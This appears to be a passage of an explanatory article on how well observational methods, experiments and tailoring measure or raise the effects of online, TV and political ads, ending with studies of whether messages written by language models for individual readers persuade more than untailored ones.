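Four-fifths of the people who saw the ad are in the second band, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.9 points. This is closer to the true effect of 0.2 points than the unadjusted difference of 1.5 points, but still far too high. Adjustment lowers the estimated lift from 300% to 82%, while the true lift is 11%. The method fails here because, within each band, people who saw the ad were more likely to be shopping for shoes that week, and the shop has no record of that.

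Matching therefore assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, seeing the ad is unrelated to whether they would have bought anyway. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness, and nobody can test it without an experiment.

### How double machine learning works

The other method, double machine learning, uses one model to predict who sees the ad, as in matching, and another to predict who buys. It is designed to correct two problems that can make an ordinary prediction model estimate an ad's effect poorly. Such models are built to give less weight to weak patterns, some of which may matter for the effect, and they also fit chance patterns in their training data.

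The researchers divided the users in each experiment into three parts and trained both models on two of them. They then applied the models to the remaining part, so that no prediction about a person came from a model that had already seen that person's result. In outline, the calculation on that part is:

effect on the exposed = [sum over exposed people of (Y − g) − sum over unexposed people of (Y − g) × e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ number of exposed people

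Y is 1 if the person bought and 0 if they didn't, g is the predicted chance that they would buy without the ad, and e is the propensity score. The first sum compares what the exposed people did with what the model predicts they would have done without the ad. The second corrects the model's mistakes, using people whose behaviour without the ad is known. If the model's predictions are 0.1 points too low for everyone, the first sum is too high by 0.1 points per exposed person, and the second sum removes that excess.

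The factor e ÷ (1 − e) gives more weight to unexposed people who resemble the exposed ones. At the shoe shop, an unexposed person in the 80% band counts as four people, and one in the 20% band counts as a quarter of a person. The 10,000 unexposed people in the 80% band therefore represent the 40,000 in that band who saw the ad. The researchers repeated the calculation with each third of the users held out and averaged the results.

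Double machine learning gives some protection against a badly fitted model, but not against missing information. If the shoe shop knew only which band each person was in, this method would also give 0.9 points.

### What the 663 experiments showed

The researchers grouped outcomes by how close they are to a purchase. The early stage includes viewing a product page or searching the site, and the middle stage includes adding an item to the basket or starting to check out. The final stage is mostly purchases, along with registrations and app launches. The table gives the median lift at each stage.

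| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An earlier draft from 2021 covered 850 experiments and used only matching, so figures quoted from it differ from these.

Matching and double machine learning both improved on the unadjusted comparison in about four out of five cases. Double machine learning was generally better, and it removed at least four-fifths of the bias in 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the stage. But its estimates still differed significantly from the experimental ones in 75% of comparisons, compared with 89% for matching.

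Double machine learning was also less dependable for individual campaigns than the medians suggest. At the final stage, the typical gap between its estimate and the experimental lift was 57 percentage points, while the typical lift was only 5%. Gordon and colleagues ranked the final-stage results by experimental lift and divided them into ten groups. In the fifth group, the median experimental lift was about 4%, but double machine learning estimated lifts below −62% for a quarter of the campaigns and above 41% for another quarter. As with attributed sales, no fixed discount would correct these errors.

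A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. If a campaign breaks even at a lift of 10%, the advertiser should run it whether the lift is 29% or 83%. But an advertiser who believes the lift is 24% when it is really 5% will keep paying for a campaign that loses money.

### Why 5,000 facts about each user weren't enough

The data included about 500 descriptive variables, thousands of stated interests (such as cooking or types of film), and people's actions on the advertiser's site over up to the past month. Most usefully, they included Facebook's prediction of how likely each person was to do what the advertiser wanted after seeing the ad. This prediction helps decide who wins an auction, so it should capture much of how people were selected to see the ad. Few advertisers or measurement companies have anything comparable.

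These data mostly describe people at one moment, but selection happens again at every auction. Facebook's records of traits and interests came from the Sunday before each campaign, and its prediction came from the first auction in which the person was considered. If a woman starts looking for running shoes ten days into a shoe campaign, Facebook's updated predictions may make her more likely to be shown the ad, but the researchers' data still describe her as she was before she started looking.

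To reconstruct who saw an ad, an analyst would need to know, for each opportunity to show it, how likely the ad was to enter the auction, how likely it was to win, and how likely the person was to scroll far enough for it to appear. That would require a record of the person's traits and the details that determined the ranking of ads at each auction, which platforms typically don't keep. The researchers estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and many separate systems and engineering teams handle them. Under its retention rules, Facebook deletes even the simpler records after a time, so the researchers had to drop some of the 850 experiments when they added double machine learning to their 2021 draft.

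They conclude that the problem lies more in the data than in the models. A 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, which they discuss, gives some support for this. He built his own system for bidding on ads, kept a record of every bid, and recovered the result of an experiment without using its control group. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the system was designed for the purpose.

Better records would also make it easier to see when people who saw the ad have no similar people to be compared with. Matching only works if some people miss the ad by luck, for instance because they were hiking without a signal, the advertiser's daily budget had run out, or they stopped scrolling too soon. If Facebook's choices depended entirely on recorded traits, an analyst with all those traits could predict perfectly who would see the ad, and no comparable people would be left. Gordon and colleagues warned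 in the earlier study that this becomes more likely as targeting improves. A platform can avoid both problems by running a full experiment or randomizing some bids. It can also use past experiments to predict the effects of other campaigns.

### Which campaigns came closest

Errors were smaller in campaigns aimed mainly at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when few people in the control group took the measured action. Gordon and colleagues think this is because there is less selection to correct when hardly anyone would have bought without the ad. Errors were generally smaller in larger experiments too, and in those where a smaller share of the test group saw the ad, which leaves more unexposed people to compare with.

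The finding about exposure does not fit well with campaign 9 in the earlier study, which had the lowest exposure and the largest error. A low share of exposed people can mean that the platform chose them very carefully, or just that the campaign had a small budget, so an advertiser can't treat it as a sign that an estimate is reliable. The average error remained high even in the most favourable groups.

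### How far the results generalize

The experimental lifts of 29%, 18% and 5% come from large US campaigns whose advertisers chose to run an experiment, so they are not estimates for Facebook ads in general. The researchers caution that other advertisers probably differ in several ways. The study also included only outcomes recorded for at least 5,000 people in the test group. Among campaigns of the same size, this favours those with larger effects.

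The adjustment methods probably fail elsewhere too, because most advertisers have poorer data than these researchers did and face the same kind of selection. The researchers conjectured this but did not test it on other platforms, and the methods might work better for an advertiser whose ads reach people more haphazardly. The researchers also had ties to Facebook. Two were employed there for three hours a week as a condition of access to the data, and the third works for its parent company, Meta, and owns Meta stock. Facebook offers advertisers its own experiments free of charge, so a finding that only experiments are reliable may suit the company. But the eBay study reached a similar conclusion using ads that eBay itself was paying for.

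## What ads do achieve, and why inflated figures lasted

In the largest collections of experiments, ads usually change behaviour a little, so eBay's losses don't mean that ads do nothing. It is much harder to find out whether the change is large enough for the ads to pay for themselves.

### Display ads on Google's network

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analyzed 432 experiments on Google's display network, which places ads on about two million websites. The average experiment reached over 4 million users and lasted 20 days. The outcomes were visits to the advertiser's site and conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wanted.

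| | Site visits | Conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that measured it | 347 | 184 |
| Median lift | 17% | 8% |
| Range of lifts, leaving out the top and bottom 5% | −1% to 214% | −9% to 83% |
| Experiments with a statistically significant gain | 195 | 53 |

If none of the ads had worked, chance would have produced about nine significant gains in visits and five in conversions. Campaigns without significant gains may also have worked, since many experiments were too small to detect an effect reliably.

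An 8% lift may or may not justify what the campaign cost, and Google did not share costs with the researchers. The advertisers were also a self-selected group with medium or large budgets and an interest in measurement. On the other hand, Google identified users by browser cookies, so the same person could be in the test group on her phone and the control group on her laptop, which makes effects look smaller than they are.

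Four weeks after the campaigns ended, the total gain in visits was on average 16% larger than on the last day, but the median increase was only 3%. In about a third of campaigns the gain shrank, which suggests that some people had just visited sooner than they otherwise would have.

### TV ads for 288 brands

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television ads on sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. The study relied on partly accidental variation in the number of ads a city gets in a given week, rather than on a randomized experiment. This variation arises because advertisers buy as much as 80% of airtime well in advance, and what they can add later depends on which slots remain and at what price. The researchers compared sales in the same store at different times, allowing for the season and for national trends.

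This works only if advertisers don't respond to brief local surges in demand. The failures of adjustment at Facebook give some reason to doubt that assumption. But targeting such surges would probably make ads look more effective than they were, and the estimates were still very low.

The median elasticity was 0.014, meaning 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15. Randomized cable TV experiments from the 1980s had found 0.05 for established products, much closer to the 0.014 median.

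For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on ads in a given week lost money, but their advertising as a whole could still have been profitable. Suppose a brand spends $10 million on ads, and the first $5 million brings in $8 million of gross profit while the second brings in $3 million. The campaign makes $1 million overall, but it would have made $3 million on half the budget. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that about a third of the brands made money on their advertising overall, although the estimate is uncertain and the true share could be higher.

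### What tracking data add to targeting

Targeting can make ads more effective, even though it also inflates estimates of their effect. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram and measured the part of this benefit that comes from off-site data. These data are records of what people do outside Meta's apps, such as a purchase that a shop's website reports to Meta. Apple has made it easier for iPhone users to refuse this tracking, and privacy laws may restrict it further.

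All the campaigns used off-site data to find people who were likely to buy. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, the researchers switched the goal to clicks on the ad, which Meta can observe without off-site data. They randomly withheld the ads from some users under both goals to estimate how many customers each version added.

With off-site data, the median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16, or about 26 extra customers per $1,000. Applying the median loss in effectiveness without the data raises the cost by 31% to $49.93, or about 20 extra customers per $1,000. About 90% of the campaigns did worse without the data, and small advertisers lost more than large ones. Ads that used off-site data also produced more customers per dollar who were still buying six months later.

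The 31% measures the value of one kind of data, not of targeting as a whole, because Meta still chose who saw the ads optimized for clicks. It also applies to a single advertiser losing the data while all others keep it. If all advertisers lost it at once, ad prices and targeting methods would change too. Wernerfelt and colleagues could count only purchases that appeared in Meta's tracking data, and two of the four worked at Meta during the research. But their sample is unusually broad because they ran the tests on live campaigns instead of waiting for advertisers to volunteer.

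### Political ads

During the 2016 US presidential election, the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomized survey experiments on dozens of television ads. The ads had small effects regardless of their message, sponsor, audience or timing. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a news release about the study, Coppock says the effects were still detectable and could decide a close election.

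Kalla and Broockman reached a starker conclusion about US general elections in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). They combined 40 earlier field experiments and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. They then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. Their evidence is strongest for mail, phone calls and canvassing. They call zero only their "best guess" for television and online ads, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones.

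These results are less contradictory than they seem. In a survey experiment, everyone in the test group sees the ad and answers questions about the candidate, while a field experiment has to reach voters during a campaign and change what they do on election day. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) quote Kalla and Broockman's finding that early persuasion had faded by election day and that attempts to persuade voters close to election day reliably failed.

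Some voters could still be persuaded. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing group, used early experiments to find out which voters its conversations persuaded. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The group chose people by how much difference a conversation made to them, much as the better of the two Yahoo! bidders chose whom to show an ad.

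A later large field experiment, cited in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, also found no average effect of social media campaigns on turnout but did find differences between subgroups. Researchers can divide voters in many ways, so such differences are easier to find by chance than an average effect. Hewitt et al. (2024) note that small effects per person can add up in a competitive race if a campaign shows enough ads. They also find it hard to predict which ads will persuade. Experiments help campaigns choose ads, but mostly benefit campaigns with enough money to show the best-performing ads widely.

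### Why small effects are hard to detect

A small experiment will often fail to detect an effect even when an ad works. If each of two groups has n people and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, the typical error due to chance in the difference between the group averages, called the standard error, is σ × √(2/n).

Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The effect then has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to keep false alarms down to 5%, plus 0.84 to succeed four times in five. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

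people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ effect²

where the variance is σ². Because the formula squares the effect, detecting one half as large takes four times as many people. In an evenly split election, the variance of a vote (1 for the candidate, 0 against) is 0.25. Detecting a shift of one percentage point therefore takes 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or 40,000 voters per group.

Purchases are much noisier. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. Its typical retailer is the one in the Yahoo! example, where customers' spending has a standard deviation of $75. The campaign costs 14 cents per customer, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so it breaks even if the ads add 28 cents of sales per customer and earns a 25% return if they add 35 cents.

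| What the retailer wants to know | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Did a campaign with a 25% return have any effect? | 35 cents | 735,000 |
| Did it return 25%, or only break even? | 7 cents | 18 million |
| Did a campaign return 10%, or only break even? | 2.8 cents | 115 million |

Suppose the retailer runs a trial with 100,000 people per group and happens to get the right answer, 35 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 31 cents in sales to a gain of $1.01, so the retailer can't tell whether the campaign was worthless or very profitable. With a million people per group, the interval narrows to between 14 and 56 cents. The retailer can now tell that the ads raised sales, but the return could still be anything from −49% to +99%.

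Small trials also overstate the effects they do detect. With 100,000 people per group, an estimate has to exceed 66 cents to be statistically significant, so every significant gain will be nearly double the true effect or more. A firm that circulates only its successful trials will have inflated figures even if each trial was properly randomized.

The median campaign in the 25 experiments reached more than a million people, yet the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. Only three experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao also imagine a trial in which 50 million Super Bowl viewers see an ad, at a cost of $1 million, and 50 million don't. Under their assumptions, a company needs at least $2.08 billion in annual revenue to afford this. But for a 5% return to stand out from the ordinary variation in sales, a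 company that keeps half of each sale can have at most $1.73 billion in revenue, so no such company could both afford the ad and learn whether it had earned 5%. The problem may be less severe for small firms and new products, where the same extra sales stand out more.

Customers' past purchases predict part of what they will spend, and adjusting for them reduced the variance in these experiments by up to 40%. By the formula, this reduces the number of people needed by the same percentage, which helps but is far from enough for the last two rows of the table.

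### Ghost ads

Another way to reduce noise is to leave out people who would never have seen the ad. An intent-to-treat comparison includes them, and on a large network they may be 97% of users. Their purchases add noise but no information about the ad's effect. They are hard to exclude from the control group, because nobody in that group sees the ad and the experimenter doesn't know which 3% would have seen it.

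Advertisers used to solve this by showing the control group an ad for a charity. Anyone who saw the charity's ad would otherwise have seen the real one. But the charity's ads cost money, and the method fails when a platform chooses audiences by how likely they are to respond. The platform shows a shoe ad to people who like shoes and a sea turtle charity's ad to people who like turtles, so the two audiences are no longer comparable.

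Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) propose in *Ghost Ads* that the platform record the ads it would have shown. When a control user opens a page, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins, the platform records a "ghost ad" for that user. It then runs the real auction without the shoe ad, and the user sees whatever wins. Afterward the shop compares people who saw its ad with control users who have a ghost ad on record.

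Google's version has an extra step because the websites in its network can reject an ad that Google sends them. Simulating the auction only for the control group would include people whose website would have refused the ad. Google therefore simulates the auction for both groups and compares the people in each group who it predicts will see the ad, whether or not they do. In one early application, 99.9% of the test users who Google predicted would see the ad did see it.

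If an ad reaches 3% of users, and spending varies just as much among the other users, ghost ads reduce the number of people an experiment needs by a factor of about 33. The gain is smaller if the users the ad doesn't reach rarely buy anything, because they then add little noise.

Johnson and colleagues used the method to test retargeting for an online sports retailer. The ads caused a 12% increase in the number of purchases, so roughly nine in ten purchases by the people who saw them would have happened anyway.

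### Why the inflated figures lasted

Even with ghost ads, a trial requires the advertiser to withhold its ads from some customers. In Lewis and Rao's example, withholding them from 735,000 people costs the retailer about $26,000 in profit if the campaign returns a 25% profit, but saves it $103,000 if the ads do nothing. Advertisers who already believe in their ads therefore expect the trial to cost the most.

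Advertisers often keep the control group small to limit this cost, and one wanted to hold out less than 2% of users. But a trial with a 2% control group needs about 13 times as many people in total to be as precise as one with equal groups. Advertisers who keep the control group this small may conclude that experiments don't tell them much.

When results are this noisy, a firm can overspend for years without any clear sign of it. Lewis and Rao found that the share of revenue spent on ads can differ more than fivefold between similar firms in the same industry. This could have other causes, but we would expect it if firms hold very different beliefs about advertising and rarely get evidence that would correct them.

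The people who could produce that evidence often have reasons not to. If an ad buyer's bonus depends on how well the boss thinks the ads worked, the buyer will want to report good results and leave out bad ones. Changing the statistical method can easily make a noisy estimate look better. A sensible boss will discount such reports, but then has little evidence of whether the ads worked. When Shapiro and colleagues talked to managers about overspending on television ads, the managers' accounts suggested several causes: worry that unprofitable ads would hurt their careers, the effort of improving a campaign, and sincere but mistaken beliefs based on poor analyses.

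Outside agencies add to the problem because they often both run a firm's search ads and report on how well the ads did. Platforms have mixed incentives. Inflated figures help them sell ads, but a large platform can also attract advertisers by offering experiments that smaller publishers can't match, and some have subsidized experiments to promote their ads. Even so, access to experiments was limited. Google launched its display experiments in 2014, but in 2017 advertisers could still get them only through its sales staff.

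The eBay study gave other firms good evidence for free when it came out in March 2013, and the BBC, *The Economist* and *Harvard Business Review* all covered it. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used Microsoft's search records to see how other companies responded. They focused on 395 firms that, like eBay, rarely had rivals advertising on searches for their name. Their comparison group was 145 firms that usually did have such rivals, and so had good reason to keep their ads.

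About 11% of the firms in eBay's position stopped advertising on their own names, relative to the comparison group. Some of the others had a defensible reason to continue, since rivals sometimes advertised in a firm's place when its ads disappeared, and firms facing that threat were less likely to stop. But a firm that was unsure could have copied eBay's test by pausing its ads for a few weeks, which takes no programming. Any such test would cause a sudden change in how often the firm advertised, and Rao and Simonov found no increase in these changes after the eBay study came out.

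Most firms already had usable evidence of whether their ads worked, because about 72% of the 395 had suddenly changed their advertising at least once during the period, perhaps when a budget ran out or new staff took over. The researchers used these changes to estimate how much each firm's ads increased its traffic. The estimates were rough, but firms whose ads had almost no effect were just as likely to be advertising at the end of the period as firms whose ads worked well.

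One explanation for why inflated figures lasted is that ads on a firm's own name lower its average cost per click, which makes the rest of its advertising look cheap. In an example based on typical figures, a click costs 6 cents on searches for the firm's name and 80 cents on other searches. If a fifth of the searches include the name, the average cost falls to 32 cents a click. A marketing manager who dropped the ads on the firm's name would save money but have to report that the cost per click had more than doubled.

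## Whether tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive

Tailoring a message means changing what it says to suit its reader. Worries about tailoring grew after the 2016 US presidential election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target political ads (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). Tailoring used to be expensive, but a language model can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost.

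People who say that tailoring works often merge three questions. Suppose the shoe shop writes an ad for introverts about the pleasure of running alone. The first question is whether the ad reaches introverts, the second is whether they like the idea of running alone, and the third is whether they buy more shoes than they would have after seeing the shop's ordinary ad. Only the third is about whether tailoring adds to persuasion, because the ad could reach introverts and appeal to them without selling more shoes than the ordinary one.

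### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence from real advertising comes from three Facebook campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used the pages people had "liked". In a database of users who had taken a personality test, for example, people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted. The researchers then targeted users with such likes.

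In one campaign for a beauty retailer, researchers wrote some ads for introverted women and others for extraverted women, then showed both kinds to both groups.

| Audience | Purchases after ads for introverts | Purchases after ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 121 (159 per million women reached) | 62 (81 per million) |
| Extraverts | 90 (114 per million) | 117 (144 per million) |

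Women who saw ads matched to their audience's personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. A study that measured only clicks would have missed the effect.

Another campaign promoted a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, a liking for new ideas and experiences. Ads matched to people's openness got 1.38 times as many clicks per person reached and 1.31 times as many installs. The remaining campaign advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. The install rate was 0.37% among people reached by an ad about winding down after a hard day, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual ad, which promised intense action.

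Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018) that Facebook's delivery system might explain these differences, because it chose which people saw each ad. The beauty campaign's results can't be explained just by one set of ads being better, because that set would have done better with both audiences. Nor can they be explained just by introverts being keener shoppers, because introverts would then have bought more after both sets. But among the introverts, Facebook could still have shown the introverted ads to women who were more likely to buy make-up than those it showed the extraverted ads.

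In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were highly unlikely to explain these results. The crossword campaign gives some reason to doubt this. Most of its gain in installs came from people low in openness, and Facebook showed the matched ad to 18,210 of them but the mismatched ad to only 8,926. The system evidently treated the two ads differently, though this doesn't prove that it chose people who were more likely to install the app.

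There is also a problem with what the beauty and crossword campaigns compared. They set matched ads against mismatched ones, and that difference has two parts:

matched − mismatched = (matched − ordinary) + (ordinary − mismatched)

The first bracket is the gain from a good fit, and the second is the loss from a bad one. An advertiser who would otherwise run an ordinary ad gains only the first, but these campaigns measured the sum. The puzzle game campaign included an ordinary ad but tested only one audience, so the tailored ad may have been better for everyone. The researchers report further evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. None of the campaigns had a group that saw no ad, so they can't show how many of the purchases and installs the ads caused.

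### How the worse ad can win an A/B test

Platforms let advertisers compare two ads with an A/B test. The platform randomly splits an audience in half and makes each half eligible to see one of the ads. Its delivery system still chooses who in each half sees the ad, so the two ads can reach different kinds of people, as happened with the charity ads that advertisers once showed to control groups. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this divergent delivery.

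Suppose the shoe shop tests ad A, which mentions marathons, against ad B, which mentions comfort. Half of the audience are keen runners, but the shop can't tell which half. Facebook's system predicts that marathons will interest runners, so it shows ad A mostly to them.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Keen runners who see the ad | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of them who click | 5% | 6% |
| Other people who see the ad | 2,000 | 8,000 |
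| Share of them who click | 1% | 2% |
| Total clicks | 420 (4.2%) | 280 (2.8%) |

Ad A gets 50% more clicks, even though ad B does better with both runners and non-runners. If each ad had reached 5,000 runners and 5,000 others, ad B would have gotten 400 clicks and ad A 300. The shop sees only the bottom row, so it picks the wrong ad.

Clicks also come from people who would have bought shoes anyway. Comparing each version with a group that sees no ad would solve that problem, but Braun and Schwartz point out that the two results still wouldn't be comparable. If ad A raised purchases by 0.1 points and ad B by 0.2 points, ad B might be more persuasive, or it might have reached people who were easier to persuade.

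Braun and Schwartz saw divergent delivery in a recruitment campaign they ran for the City of Detroit in 2018. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, which showed a man in the foreground. That difference is small, but sex is one of the few traits Facebook reports to advertisers, and the audiences could have differed more in traits it doesn't report.

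*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's own records for a much broader check, covering 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 lift tests, which compare an ad with no ad. It compared the groups within each test on demographic traits, activity on Meta's apps and the numerical profile Meta uses to rank ads for each person. The groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations on 22% of these comparisons in A/B tests, but only 0.16% in lift tests.

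Some of that 22% arises because advertisers often give the two ads different budgets or audiences. But when the settings were the same, large differences still appeared in 14.4% of comparisons for campaigns that aimed for sales or similar actions, and in about 5% for campaigns that aimed only to make people aware of a product. These differences almost disappeared when advertisers also used a single still image per ad and each person saw the ad about once. Only 20 tests met all these conditions, and 17 of them came from a wider search.

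Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, regard divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns may well want to know how each would do with the people Facebook would show it to. But an A/B test counts only the sales that Meta attributes to the ads, so it doesn't show which campaign would add more sales. It also can't show whether introverts respond better to introverted ads, unless delivery happens to be balanced.

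### Choosing an ad for each voter

Researchers can avoid this problem in a survey experiment by randomly assigning the messages. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) did this in a study of political microtargeting, the use of personal data to choose messages for voters. The MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the study's two phases.

More than 23,000 people took part in the first phase. Some saw one of many video ads about either a US immigration bill or a universal basic income, while a control group read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on each kind of person. In the second phase, they randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to the control group, a random ad, the ad that had worked best overall, or the ad the model chose for them.

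Ads chosen using one trait, such as party affiliation, were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. That is a demanding comparison, because a campaign without targeting would probably use its best ad. Using as many as four traits brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

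The model in this study chose among finished ads, none written for a particular voter, using evidence of how each had changed the opinions of similar people. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that real campaigns find such evidence hard to get because they rarely learn how someone voted, whereas a shop can see whether a customer bought something.

### Messages that a model writes for one reader

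Most trials with language models have given the model a description of the reader and left it to infer what would persuade them. Trials published before 2025 used models far weaker than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the results depend on what the tailored message is compared with.

In studies from 2024, Matz and another group of colleagues had ChatGPT fit messages to people's personality or politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages did better than untailored ones, both on how persuasive people found them and on how willing people were to pay or donate. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that people rated political ads as slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. They calculated that a better match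 would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which doesn't show whether the ad would change their vote.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead. They asked people about their demographics and politics, and GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people got a message tailored to their real traits, some got one tailored to the wrong traits, and others got an untailored one. The table shows how much each type of message changed support for the position it argued, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

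| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On NATO, messages tailored to the reader beat those tailored to the wrong traits by more than four points. Comparing only those two groups would have made tailoring look effective. But untailored messages did better than either, so the apparent advantage on this issue came entirely from the harm done by tailoring to the wrong traits. Averaged across issues, the difference between correctly tailored and untailored messages could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader, up to nine, didn't reliably help either.

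One possible reason is that GPT-4 didn't tailor its messages very well. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about four points more likely to say the message would persuade someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for a stereotype of each group. If so, their result doesn't show how much more persuasive well-tailored messages would be.

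### The figure of 81.2%

Tailoring might work better in a conversation, where the model can respond to what a person says. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward their opponent's side.

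The odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher after a debate with GPT-4 using personal details than after a debate with a human who had none. This comparison changes both the debater and the access to personal details. When neither had the details, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the details therefore raised the odds for GPT-4 by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). Human debaters who received the same details did no better than those who didn't.

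Because of a calculation error, the original article reported the increase from GPT-4's use of personal details as statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* published in September 2026, Salvi and colleagues gave the 95% confidence interval as −2.9% to +127.6%. The trial was too small to show whether the details more than doubled the odds or made no difference.

Other researchers have misread the 81.2% as the gain from personalization alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the advantage over a persuader with no personal data, and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. Its experiment used personalized text in every condition where a model tried to persuade people, so it couldn't test whether personalization is decisive.

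### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored, untailored and wrongly tailored messages in two experiments. Each participant saw six short posts asking for donations to different cancer charities. People wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Each tailored post addressed one of 24 profiles that combined age, sex, politics and religiosity. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

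In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than untailored ones, and posts tailored to the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for untailored posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to the wrong profile.

The second experiment reused the model's posts but had new human writers, who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves. The new writers may explain why tailoring helped only in the second experiment, but the gain didn't differ clearly between human and model posts, and chance could also have played a part. All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored post could win money that would otherwise have gone to another charity, and the experiments can't show whether tailoring makes people give more in total.

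### Model-written ads on Meta

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored messages as real ads instead of in a survey. They used language models to write ads for a *Guardian* travel article and aimed them at four groups in the UK: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. For each group, they ran five versions on Meta's platforms for three days: a picture with no text, one version with untailored text, and three with tailored text. The tailored texts changed the tone, added themes that might interest the group, or emphasized parts of the article that suited it.

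Overall, none of the three kinds of tailoring improved engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and similar interactions. A tone meant for older people may have put them off. Of those who saw that version, 14% engaged, compared with 19% for the untailored text, though only 13% engaged with the picture alone.

These results don't show that tailoring failed to persuade people. Meta's A/B testing tool doesn't deliver ads at random, so El Fraihi and colleagues don't treat the results as estimates of tailoring's effect. They also had no comparison group that saw no ads, and engagement doesn't show whether anyone's opinions or later behaviour changed. Only about 500 to 800 people saw each version, so they could have missed modest differences even in engagement.

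The researchers also asked 800 people outside the platform which ad text they found most appealing. Men, women and young adults most often chose the untailored text. Older people preferred the text with added themes, but thought others like them would prefer the tailored tone, which had done poorly on Meta.

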